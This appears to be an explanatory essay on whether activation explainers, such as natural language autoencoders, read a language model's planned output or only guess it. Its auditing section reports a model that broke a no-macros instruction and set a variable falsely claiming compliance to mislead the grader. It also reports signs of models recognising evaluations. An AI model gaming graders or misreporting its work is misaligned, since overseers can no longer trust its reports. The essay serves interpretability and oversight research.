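# Do explanations of a model's activations that predict the coming text report the model's own computation, or the explainer's guess?

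## Activations, explainers and explanations that look ahead

An activation explainer is a language model that receives part of another language model's internal state and describes it in ordinary English. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, have built such tools since early 2024 because the internal state is a mass of numbers that no person can read. The descriptions often mention text that the model under study has not written yet, and the model often goes on to write it. When it does, the explainer may have found the coming words in the internal state, or it may have recovered the topic and guessed the rest, since language models are trained to guess what comes next.

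### From text to activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. It gives each token a vector, a list of numbers that is thousands long in a large model, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings information from earlier positions into the vector at the current one, and then a small neural network transforms the result. The layer adds the output of each step to the incoming vector, so the vector accumulates information from layer to layer. The model uses the final layer's vector at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It draws the next token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

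An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. Attention reaches only backwards, so the activation at the end of a line of verse depends only on that line and the text before it. Any statement about the next line in an explanation of that activation is therefore a prediction. The activation must contain some information about the next token, because the model computes next-token probabilities from these vectors, but this requirement does not extend to a rhyme seven words away.

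The numbers in an activation come without labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, recounts how Geoffrey Hinton showed in 1986 that a network can learn to spread one concept over many units. When it does, inspecting an activation entry by entry helps little, because no single entry stands for "rabbit". Researchers can instead fit a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect one property, such as whether a film review is favourable. But they have to think of each property beforehand and label new examples for it.

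### Language models as readers of activations

Explainers are meant to get around that restriction. A language model already turns vectors of this kind into prose whenever it writes, so it might do the same with a vector it is given.

In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) took an activation from one run of a model and used it to replace the activation of a placeholder in a second run, in a prompt such as "Tell me facts about X". The second run then continues as though the placeholder had carried the first activation's content. With activations from successive layers at the last token of "Alexander the Great", the output was first about Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander.

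In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) independently developed much the same method. They prompt the model to repeat or summarize a message, and insert the activation where the message would be. Neither method needs further training when the same model produces the activation and explains it.

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) added training by fine-tuning a language model, the explainer, on activations paired with questions and answers. In a typical training example, the target model (the one under study) is instructed to talk like a pirate. The explainer receives activations from that conversation and must answer a question about the assistant's manner.

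Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broadened this method into a general question-answering tool, which they called an activation oracle. They added yes-or-no questions about many kinds of text to the training, along with a task in which the explainer must produce up to twenty of the tokens before or after the activation. The explainer was therefore trained partly to predict the coming text.

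*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains activations without asking questions about them. It uses a natural language autoencoder (NLA), developed at the AI company Anthropic. The explainer is an activation verbalizer (AV), which turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. An activation reconstructor (AR) then tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone, and training favours descriptions that allow a close rebuild.

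Every one of these explainers has a language prior, meaning the expectations about what comes next that a language model brings to any text from its general knowledge and the context it has. Chen and colleagues ran into it early. Suppose the explainer writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The activation may have held that whole thought, or it may have held only "Mount Everest", after which the model ran on by itself. To tell these apart they scored each word of an explanation by subtraction:

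score of a word = (its probability with the activation in place) − (its probability without the activation)

The words already written are the same in both terms. A high score is good evidence that the activation mattered to that word, but a low score is harder to interpret because a word that both the activation and the preceding words support will also score low. Ghandeharioun and colleagues similarly warned that, in their own method, the computation after the paste can add information, so the output does not prove that the activation stored all of it.

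### A rabbit at the line break

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the model Claude Opus 4.6 the opening of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model completed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Earlier work on a smaller Claude model had suggested that the rhyme word is already under consideration at the end of the first line. They therefore took the activation at the line break, before any word of the second line existed, and passed it to the NLA. The AV produced five paragraphs:

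- A limerick or poem with a comic punchline, probably about a rabbit. Two possible endings: "Because he was a greedy rabbit" and "For that is the habit of a rabbit".
- Playful children's verse or nonsense poetry under the header "Foolish poetry!", likely about a rabbit who steals or eats carrots.
- An amateur's silly writing exercise, with quotations of a request for help with rhymes and of a line about wearing a white jacket. The next line probably continues a joke about an animal that has spotted the carrot.
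- A familiar joke template in which the second line reveals the subject: "A hopping, hungry rabbit", or "Because he was a rabbit", or an actor in a rabbit suit.
- The end of the text: a final token "rabbit", then a line break. Possible continuations are "Because that's what rabbits do", "He was a hungry rabbit", "That silly habit" and "For all you know, it was a rabbit".

The explanation correctly predicts the rhyme word. Six of its nine suggested endings finish on "rabbit", as does the line Opus 4.6 wrote. None of the nine is that line, though two share its theme of hunger.

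The explanation is much less accurate about the text that already existed. The prompt had no header, no plea for help and no white jacket. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the jacket as an example of hallucination. The line ended in "grab it" and a comma, but the AV gave "rabbit" as the final token before the line break, placing the coming rhyme word in text already written. This error would make sense if the activation carried a strong trace of "rabbit" and the AV got the word's position wrong, but it would make equal sense if the AV were composing a plausible nursery rhyme and adding rabbits wherever they fitted.

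Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the explanation as a sign that, at the line break, Opus 4.6 represents a plan to end on "rabbit", and they support this with an experiment in which editing the explanation changes the rhyme. The summary for general readers states with less hedging that the model plans its rhyme ahead of time. The explanation alone is not enough to support that conclusion, because a person who knew some English verse and saw only the first line would very likely say "rabbit" too. The word rhymes with "grab it", and rabbits go with carrots. To make that guess, the AV needed to recover only that the text was light verse, that it involved a carrot and that somebody grabbed it, all of which appears in the explanation.

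The AV also started its training as a copy of the target model. If it had read the first line as plain text, it would probably have finished the couplet much as Opus 4.6 did, because the two models write in nearly the same way. We should therefore expect the AV's guess to match what Opus 4.6 eventually wrote even if the activation held no plan.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the AV could in principle draw inferences beyond what the activation encodes and describe structure that is not there. They add that the AV receives one activation and not the whole text, which should leave it less material for its own inferences. That is a reasonable point for a long transcript full of scattered clues, but this limit does little to prevent guessing in the couplet, where a good guess needs only one short line.

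### Why auditors need to know

The rhyme itself has no practical consequences. But Anthropic also uses NLAs in safety audits before it releases a model, and those explanations concern what the model intends or suspects but does not put into words.

One such case comes from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had instructions to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway, and at the top of its script it set a variable declaring that it had used none. NLA explanations from that transcript treated the variable as a trick to mislead the grader, although the model's written output contained no such reasoning. If the AV found that intention in the activation, the auditors learned something about the model that they could not have seen otherwise. But an alert programmer reading the script would suspect the same trick, and the AV may have inferred it from the script in the same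 way. In that case, the auditors got another interpretation of the transcript, which doesn't show what the model intended.

The same doubt applies to statistics drawn from the explanations. Anthropic reports that NLA explanations showed signs of the model knowing it was being evaluated on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known public set of coding tasks, against less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. Some of the explanations name the benchmark. But the explainer, which descends from the same Claude model, may well recognize a SWE-bench problem from its gist. The 26% measures the target's suspicion only to the extent that the explainer took that suspicion from the activation rather than recognizing the problem itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues defend the measure with experiments in which they steered the model's representation of being tested and reworded the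 prompts. The measure changed as they had predicted, but they grant that no one can observe the model's true belief. A suspicion the model never voices also can't be checked against later text, as the forecast for the couplet could be checked against its second line.

### The question

When Anthropic introduced activation oracles, it cautioned that their answers might reflect the oracle's understanding more than the target's, and that in the worst case the oracle might make up plausible guesses. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an explainer could match a perfect reader of activations by reconstructing the surrounding text and answering only from that text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) asks whether such descriptions convey the target's knowledge or the explainer's.

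When an explanation of an activation correctly predicts the coming text, did the explainer get that prediction from something the target model represented at that position, or did it make the prediction itself, from its language prior and whatever it could recover of the text so far?

If the first line of the couplet stayed the same but the target model planned to write "habit" instead of "rabbit", an explainer that reads the plan from the activation would change its forecast. An explainer that guesses from the gist would still predict "rabbit", because the gist would be the same.

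Opus 4.6 may have represented "rabbit" at the line break even if the AV only guessed the word. The AV's claim would then be faithful, meaning true of what the target model represents at that position, but its appearance in the explanation would not be evidence of a plan. Correctness is a weaker standard than faithfulness, because a forecast can come true even if the target had not settled on anything when the explainer made it.

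Readability is a separate property. The invented line about the white jacket is good English. In an extreme case from *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an NLA that began its training on implausible statements rebuilt activations almost as well as ordinary NLAs did, but nearly everything it wrote remained implausible.

An explanation can also be useful when we don't know where its content came from. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one Russian case, the NLA explanations kept referring to Russian well before the model wrote any, which led Anthropic's researchers to suspect their training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language. They could find these faulty examples without knowing how the explainer had arrived at "Russian".

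## Three sources of a correct forecast

The word "rabbit" could have got into the explanation of the couplet in three ways. The explainer may be reading, as auditors hope. In that case, Opus 4.6 has computed by the line break that its next line should end on "rabbit", the activation holds that forecast, and the explainer puts it into words. The explainer may instead be guessing from the gist, where the activation holds only the gist of the text so far, and the explainer recovers that gist and finds the rhyme itself. This combines text inversion, the recovery of the input from an activation, with the explainer's own inference. Or the explainer may be guessing blind, taking nothing from the activation and writing whatever such explanations usually contain.

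Blind guessing is unlikely to have produced the rabbit forecast, because few texts are about rabbits. It is a more serious worry for explainers that answer questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that if an auditor asked an activation oracle whether the model thought its user was Russian, the question alone would suggest a plausible answer. One of the oracles they trained themselves, when asked about a request for help bypassing electronic locks, came up with an unrelated story about memorable brand names. An NLA gets the same prompt with every activation, so the prompt gives it no such hint.

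Li and colleagues use the question of which country Alice comes from to illustrate the difference between reading and guessing from the gist. If the target model's activations encode Alice's country, the explainer can report it from them. But the explainer may recover only the sentence about Alice and then answer from its own information about her. When both models have the same information about Alice, the answer is the same either way.

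One explanation can also draw on several sources. The carrot in the couplet's explanation almost certainly came from the activation, while nothing in the prompt accounts for the white jacket. An activation might also contain only part of a forecast, such as that a comic animal will end the line, and the explainer might then fill in the species.

### Chalnev's objection and Anthropic's reply

Chalnev, whom Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit with independently developing a similar method, raised guessing from the gist as a problem for the whole approach. The part that writes the description, which Chalnev calls the decoder, "does its own thinking". If it can work out the input from context in the activation, it can reason further and report conclusions that the activation never contained. Suppose a researcher wants to know how far a model has got in a calculation. A decoder that can recover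 the problem could solve it while writing the description, so the right intermediate result could appear there whether or not the model had reached it. The worry is now common enough that *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls text inversion "the usual objection" to reading activations in natural language.

Anthropic's researchers concede that the AV could infer things beyond the activation when they compare NLAs with simpler tools, such as linear probes and sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a few learned components. Those tools apply simple operations to the activation and presumably have less capacity to produce claims it doesn't support. With an NLA, nobody can tell which part of the activation led to a given sentence.

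Their argument that the AV receives only one vector comes from a different part of the paper and does not address Chalnev. That part discusses how to find out whether a model suspects it is being tested. One could ask the model afterwards, but it would then reread the whole conversation and might combine clues it had not put together while writing. The AV has no conversation to reread, so they speculate that it is "structurally less able" to combine clues in this way.

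The argument is sensible as a comparison with asking the model afterwards. But the AV may still guess quite well, even if it guesses less well than a model with the whole transcript. How well depends on how much of the text it can recover from one vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find partial inversion, with explanations that sometimes quote the context word for word. They rule out full inversion because an explanation has fewer than 500 tokens and many of the training texts are longer. But a limit on the explanation's length doesn't limit what the AV can take into account while writing it.

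### How much of the text one vector can hold

In principle, one vector can hold the entire input text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that models of this kind map different input texts to different internal representations. They found no two texts with the same representation in billions of comparisons on six models, and they built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input from the activations. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the proof's main result covers only the final vector at the last token position. NLAs read a vector from an earlier layer. The proof also treats activations as real numbers, whereas computers store them with limited precision. So the theorem doesn't establish what an AV can recover in practice, but it removes any general reason to think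 that one vector must be too small to contain the text.

There is a limit in the other direction as well. Let X be the text so far, H the activation and Y a continuation that a human author wrote. The mutual information I(Y; X) measures how much knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. With the target's weights fixed, H is a function of X, because the same text always gives the same vector. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, then says that

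I(Y; H) ≤ I(Y; X)

Processing a text can't add information about how it continues, so an activation contains at most as much of that information as the text does. If no two texts produce the same activation, the activation contains all of it.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) made this argument against researchers who trained classifiers to find grammar in the vectors of BERT, an early language model, and took success as a sign that BERT had learned grammar. BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does, so even a perfect classifier would teach us only about language. Similarly, if the first line of a couplet makes the rhyme predictable, a good enough explainer can predict the rhyme from the activation, whether or not the target has begun to work out a rhyme.

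Pimentel and colleagues go further and call it a false dichotomy to ask whether a classifier found the structure in the representation or learned the task for itself, because the two don't differ in terms of mutual information. But this distinction is nearly the same as the one between reading and guessing from the gist, so mutual information is the wrong measure here. Their method of subtracting what a reduced version of the representation already reveals is still useful. When they used a context-free vector for each word as the reduced version, BERT's advantage in identifying parts of speech disappeared in six of eleven languages. For a forecast, the natural reduced version is the gist, and the aim is to measure what the activation reveals about the next line beyond that.

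### What computation adds

Decrypting a message adds no information in the sense used so far, since the plain text was recoverable from the encrypted one all along. It obviously helps anyone who wants to know what the message says. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn this observation into a definition. They fix a family V of predictors that the reader is able to use, such as all linear classifiers. Then they compare the best predictor in V that sees X with the best one that sees nothing:

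I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V is the lowest average surprise about Y that any predictor in V can achieve, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the true outcome. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. If V is limited, the data-processing inequality fails, so computation can create usable information. For example, an encrypted message has almost no usable information for a reader who can't break the code, and decrypting it creates plenty.

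A language model's layers could process a couplet in a similar way. A reader can get "rabbit" from "grab it" only by finding a rhyme. After enough layers, the vector at the line break might encode "rabbit" in a form that a linear probe could detect. If so, the target model has made a forecast and the explainer can read it. If getting the word from the vector takes much more computation, the explainer has done most of the forecasting. Reading and guessing from the gist are therefore two ends of a scale of how much computation it takes to get from the vector to the word.

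A full-sized language model is therefore a poor tool for telling them apart, because its family V is enormous. It can also perform the target's own computation. Anthropic's NLAs take the activation from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the target, and the AV began as a copy of the target. In NLAs for open models, the researchers scale the activation well above the size of an ordinary input vector before inserting it. They hypothesize that it then passes through the AV's early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers that can process it. If they are right, the AV's later layers may carry out the same steps as the target's remaining layers. The AV could then name a rhyme that the target would only find a few layers later.

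*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also describes a conditional version of the measure: the information that one variable makes usable beyond what another already offers. An activation can add usable information for a reader who already has the text, but how much it adds depends on the reader. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) give an example in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, though they don't use these terms. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. The model received either the text itself or NLA descriptions of four to eight of its own activations from that text. Across 32 ways of asking the question, it almost always did better with the descriptions. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the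 text alone than Qwen3-8B did with either input.

So the text contained the answers, as the data-processing inequality requires, but Qwen3-8B could not state them when asked. Bazzani and Mossing take this as a sign of latent knowledge, something the model represents but can't report. They may well be right, but they chose these traits partly because an assistant is probably not trained to talk about them, so the failure may come from how Qwen3-8B answers questions. The explainer began as the same model and then learned to describe texts. It might have recovered some eighteenth-century phrasing from the activation and inferred the period on its own.

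### What could be news to someone who has the text

The argument from the data-processing inequality applies to a continuation that a human wrote, but not to one that the target is about to write, because that also depends on the target's weights. Someone who has the first line of the couplet but doesn't know the weights can't be sure whether this model will write "rabbit" or "habit". The activation depends on both the text and the weights, so that person can learn something new from it. Weights can also store passages from the training data. If the target has memorized an obscure poem, a reader who has never seen the poem may be able to learn the next line from the activation, even though a human wrote that line.

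Bazzani and Mossing make the same distinction when they compare two similar tests. In both, the model sees about thirty multiple-choice questions in a row, each with a black square beside one option. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues check whether the explanation correctly reports that the square marks the right answers or the wrong ones, which anyone can verify by looking at the questions. Bazzani and Mossing mark the right answer thirty times and then a wrong one, and select the cases where the model gets the last question wrong. To find out whether the square caused the error, they remove it and run the model again. Reading the text can't establish the cause, although a good judge of models might guess it. The activation may not establish it either, since a model need not represent what it would have answered without the square.

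An explainer copied from the target can easily guess even the target's own behaviour. If the explainer reads the activations, its forecast reflects the target's prediction from the full text. If it guesses, its forecast reflects its own prediction from the gist of the text. The two forecasts agree when the models make similar predictions from the same text and the gist keeps whatever matters for the next line. Copying the target meets the first condition, and ordinary text mostly meets the second, because topic and style largely determine what comes next. The forecasts differ when a small detail missing from the gist changes the continuation, or when the target has learned something that the explainer hasn't. It may be possible to create the latter case by fine-tuning the target, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs seem to keep working on fine-tuned versions of the target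 they were trained on, though they did not study this carefully.

### Weighing a correct forecast

How much a correct forecast should change our minds depends on how likely it was under each account. By Bayes' rule, we multiply the odds that the explainer reads by a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (probability of the forecast if the explainer reads) ÷ (probability of the forecast if it guesses from the gist)

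The figures in the table are invented for illustration. They start from a belief of 0.5 in reading and 0.5 in guessing from the gist.

| What the explainer does | Probability if it reads | Probability if it guesses | Likelihood ratio | Belief in reading afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names "rabbit", the obvious rhyme | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Misses "rabbit" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Names a planned word that few would guess | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 | 0.99 |
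| Misses that word | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

If the explainer names "rabbit", the probability that it is reading the activations rises only from 0.5 to 0.6, because a guesser would have named it too. If it names an improbable word that the target was planning, the probability rises to about 0.99. The improbable word is also the riskier test, because a miss is strong evidence against reading. That assumes a reading explainer detects odd plans as well as ordinary ones. If it detects them only 30% of the time, a hit is still 30 times as likely from reading as from guessing, but a miss is much weaker evidence.

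A long run of correct forecasts is weak evidence until someone has measured how often a guesser succeeds on the same texts. If we assume a guesser succeeds 60% of the time, ten ordinary couplets, all forecast correctly, give a combined ratio of about 58 if they are independent. If the guesser's success rate is actually 85%, each couplet gives a ratio of 1.06, and all ten give less than 1.8.

Mentioning the obvious rhyme is still evidence against a blind guess. Suppose that an explainer with no information from the activation would mention a rabbit in one explanation out of a hundred. An explainer that has the gist is then sixty times as likely to mention one. Chen and colleagues use this contrast when they compare each word with and without the activation. Their comparison can expose a blind guess, but a word that the explainer inferred from the gist will also score well.

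### Claims about the text, the vector and the run

When an NLA writes that a text is "likely about a rabbit", it is unclear whether this is a claim about the poem or about the model. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, sorts true statements by what would settle them:

- The transcript settles some statements by itself, for instance that the first line mentions a carrot.
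- The activation settles a statement if it holds for every forward pass, meaning every run of a model over a text, that could have produced exactly this vector.
- The largest set contains everything true of the actual forward pass, including its weights, its input and all the computation in between. The other two sets lie inside it.

The first two sets overlap, but neither needs to contain the other. An activation need not encode every detail of the text, so someone who sees only activations may answer questions about the text less accurately than someone who reads it. For oversight, the most valuable statements are those that can be verified from the activation but not from the transcript, such as statements about the model's plans. Adding the activation to the transcript can improve a reader's accuracy only on statements that can't be verified from the transcript alone. Denamganaï's experiment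 covers only statements that can be.

These definitions treat the weights as part of what varies from one forward pass to another. This matters because, if the weights are known and the run involves no randomness, the transcript in principle determines everything about the forward pass. The activation adds information only for people who don't know the weights or, like everyone who works with large models, can't work out from them what the model will do. The information argument led to the same conclusion.

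The statement that the next line ends on "rabbit" belongs to none of the three sets, because the forward pass is over before that line exists. Auditors want the statement that Opus 4.6 expects the line to end on "rabbit", which is about the forward pass. If the line does end on "rabbit", that directly confirms the statement about the poem, but it supports the statement about the model only through the kind of weighing described above.

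### Represented and used

A model may also represent something without acting on it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem to solve with a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492 instead of the right answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. They then used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal component contributed to an output. One component represented numbers ending in 92 and was active on the tool's result. Another represented numbers ending in 91 and came from an answer the model had worked out while reading the question. The second component had more influence on the model's answer. An explainer that reported "492" at the tool's result would have correctly described what the model represented there but wrongly predicted its answer.

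Researchers test whether a model uses what it represents by changing its internal state and watching the output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) holds explanations to this standard and describes an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated a component for Texas before it answered "Austin". When researchers replaced that component with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the description of the component had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed as they predicted.

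Šekrst and Geld add that such an experiment shows a causal link but doesn't settle what the state is. They discuss a case in which Opus 4.6's instructions said that even numbers would earn a reward. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model with an edited explanation that said "penalized", its choice of numbers changed. The state could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions, or a leaning towards certain outputs, because the same steering would affect any of these. Likewise, the state at the line break in the couplet could be a plan to write "rabbit" or an expectation that any author would write it there, and steering either one towards "mouse" could change the rhyme.

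## What activations hold about text not yet written

An explainer can read a forecast from an activation only if the target model has made one. Researchers can look for forecasts without an explainer by fitting small probes to activations or tracing and altering the model's computation. The results depend heavily on the kind of text and the position within it.

### Why a next-token predictor might prepare for later

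Developers train a language model to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. The loss at each position measures only how little probability the model gave the token that came next, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of these losses. But attention lets later positions use activations from earlier ones, so a value the model computes early can reduce the loss at a much later position.

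Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, located this effect in the gradient, the set of slopes that determines how training changes each weight. Let ℓ_j be the loss at position j, and θ_i the weights as the model uses them at position i (they are the same weights everywhere). Then

gradient = Σ_i ∂ℓ_i/∂θ_i + Σ_{i<j} ∂ℓ_j/∂θ_i

The terms with one index improve each position's own prediction, while the terms that pair two positions change the computation at position i to help a later position j. The paired terms let a model learn what Wu and colleagues call pre-caching, which is computing something that is useless now but will help later. In their alternative explanation, called breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to help later too.

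In the couplet, a model that pre-caches might select "rabbit" at the line break, although that doesn't help it predict the next word, "His". A model that leaves breadcrumbs might represent the text as comic verse about a hungry animal because that helps it predict "His", then use the same information to predict "rabbit" at the end of the line.

Wu and colleagues measured pre-caching by training models without the gradient terms that pair two different positions. These "myopic" models can still read earlier activations, but they aren't trained to store anything there for later use. If they do almost as well as ordinary models, breadcrumbs are enough to explain most of the ordinary models' performance.

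They first tried this on an artificial task that rewards preparation. At each position n, the model receives a random number x_n and a switch. If the switch is off, it must output x_n. If the switch is on, which happens with probability p, it must output

sin(10x_{n−1}) + sin(10x_{n−2}) + … + sin(10x_{n−10})

A two-layer model can do this well if it computes each sine when the number arrives and adds up the stored values later. With p = 0.01, any given sine has a 90% chance of never being needed (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). Ordinary models learned to compute it anyway, and a linear probe found it in their activations after the first layer. The probe could not have computed the sine from x_n, because x_n and sin(10x_n) have practically no linear relationship. The myopic models did little better than a model that always outputs zero.

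Natural text gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, on passages of 64 tokens. Myopic training raised the loss only from 3.28 to 3.40, while a version that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of earlier text. They concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do with language. In the larger Pythia models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between myopic and ordinary training grew with size. However, these models had ordinary training before the experiment, and passages of 64 tokens are too short to show preparation over longer distances.

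Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn later found a much larger gap (*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, 2026). They trained tiny models on simple children's stories, again in pieces of 64 tokens.

| Experiment | Setting | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Artificial task, p = 0.01 | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-2, short passages | 3.28 | 3.40 |
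| Rofin and colleagues | Tiny models, children's stories | 2.53 | 3.29 |

The artificial task uses a different loss from the other two, so losses can be compared only within a row. The results on stories show that pre-caching can matter for ordinary language, though apparently not for grammar, since probes for parts of speech did about equally well on myopic and ordinary models.

However, a model can pre-cache information about earlier text without forecasting what comes next. In one of Rofin and colleagues' toy tasks, the model has to find which tokens most often followed an "A". It must first mark each position where the preceding token was an "A", for use at later positions. The myopic models could not learn to do this.

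They tested the link to forecasting directly in Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. They removed one learned component of an activation at a time and calculated

Q = (change in the predictions of later tokens) ÷ (change in the prediction of the next token)

A high Q suggests pre-caching. Rofin and colleagues also fitted linear maps from the activation to tokens up to five places ahead, and checked which components those maps relied on. The components most useful for predicting those later tokens tended to have a low Q, meaning that they mainly helped predict the next token. The researchers call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It is good evidence for short distances in mixed text, but the end of the couplet is more than five tokens after the line break.

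They add a third way for information about later text to get into an activation. Since a model applies the same weights at every position, a computation it learned because it is useful at one position will also run at positions where it isn't useful. A mechanism for finding rhymes, which the model needs at the end of the second line, might already run at the end of the first.

A breadcrumb, meaning information the model uses to predict the next word that also helps predict later ones, can be as useful to an explainer as a plan. If a model is about to write "New" because its activation represents "New York City", the activation contains a forecast of three words, even though only the first affects the current loss. But if the breadcrumb is just the topic and style, the explainer must make the forecast itself.

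### Reading a few tokens ahead

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure how far ahead text can be predicted from a single activation in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City", and they tried to recover "York" and "City" from the activation at "in".

Their best method inserted the activation into a second run of GPT-J, after a prompt of ten vectors that they had tuned to make the second run continue as the original had. At its best layer, this method predicted the token after next correctly more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a table of word-pair frequencies. They tested up to three tokens beyond the next one. Accuracy was no better even within names of several tokens, at 44%, 42% and 37% for the three distances.

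Accuracy for these later tokens peaked in the middle layers, while accuracy for the next token peaked in the last layer. After "Marty McFly from", the readout from the early layers gave places such as Australia and Boston. In higher layers it gave a film, and then "Back to the Future".

Two choices made the task easier. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. They also gave the second run the tokens in between, so its input already included "New York" when it had to produce "City".

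As in Patchscopes, the computation after the paste can add to the prediction. Pal and colleagues also fitted linear maps to the activations. For positions ending in a lowercase word that starts with a space, two kinds of linear map reached 20.8% and 26.4% at layer 14, against 51.9% for the tuned prompt. Pal and colleagues suggest that GPT-J's parameters make information accessible that a linear map can't extract. The linear results are better evidence of a forecast that the model had already computed, but they are only slightly above those of the word-pair table.

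### Past text already predicts future text

The tuned prompt was right 26% of the time when GPT-J's confidence was below 30%, and 95% of the time when its confidence was above 90%. The activation could hold a forecast that becomes clearer as the model grows more certain. The same pattern would also appear if the activation held only the past, because a decoder can guess more of what follows a predictable phrase like "Madison Square Garden is located in" than of what follows "I went to".

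Neuroscientists ran into this problem with brain recordings of people listening to stories. They represented each word as a vector and used a coming word's vector to predict the brain activity recorded before that word began. The predictions were better than chance, and better for predictable words than for surprising ones. Some researchers took these two results as hallmarks of pre-activation, in which the brain activates a word's representation before the person hears it.

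Other researchers reproduced both results with magnetic recordings of brain activity, then ran the same analysis without the brain recordings. They used each word's vector to predict the vectors of the words before it, and both results appeared again. Both also appeared in the audio of the speech. An audio recording does not predict anything, so the effect must have come from the stories themselves. Neighbouring words share topics, grammar and stock phrases, so a coming word carries some information about the words before it.

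The researchers also tried to correct for the overlap by subtracting from each word's vector whatever the preceding word's vector could predict. This removed the effect among the vectors, but the corrected vectors still predicted the sound of the speech before each word. The correction was not enough because it removed information about the past only from the vectors, not from the speech they were compared with.

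Activations contain a lot of information about the earlier text, so work on forecasts in language models needs the same control. Pimentel and colleagues provide one version by subtracting what plain word vectors already reveal, provided that the decoder is equally powerful in both cases. Pal and colleagues' word-pair table is only a partial control, because it is a far weaker predictor than the language model that decoded the activations. Wu and colleagues' artificial task has the control built in, since the probe can't calculate a sine and the target model must therefore have done it.

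### Properties of a whole response

Some experiments look for properties of an entire answer instead of particular words. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained small neural networks as probes on the activations from a prompt, before the model had written anything. The probes had to predict six properties of the response:

- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution
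- which animal would appear in a story
- which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether it would take the right side on a factual claim.

On open models with seven or eight billion parameters, the probes beat random guessing on the four tasks with fixed categories, and their predictions of length and number of steps correlated with the real values. The probes also carried over between datasets, such as from one collection of math problems to another. Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan at least part of their response as soon as they have processed the prompt.

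Beating random guessing is not enough to support that conclusion. A question about why oceans matter to the global ecosystem invites a long answer, and a problem with more quantities usually takes more steps. A probe could predict the length or the number of steps from simple features of the prompt, even if the model hadn't decided anything about its response. Dong and colleagues argue that simple correlations don't explain their results, because accuracy builds up through the layers. But the model's representation of the question also improves through the layers, so accuracy would rise in the same way if the probe relied on the question.

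The model's choice of option is harder to attribute to the probe's own guess. In one question, Sammy wanted to go where the people were, and "populated areas" is one of five options. Anyone who understands the question can predict the answer, but probe accuracy in these tasks levelled off at around 32 hidden units, and a probe that small can't understand the question. If it can still find the model's eventual choice, the target's layers must have done most of the computation behind that choice before the model writes its explanation. This is probably the best evidence for a stored forecast among the six tasks.

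Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers. The estimates from base models, which have had no training as assistants, showed almost no correlation with the true length, and those from most assistants were only slightly better. The probes predicted the length much better. This may mean the activations hold a plan the models can't report, but the comparison is uneven because the probes trained on many examples of each model's response lengths, while the models had at most a few examples in the prompt.

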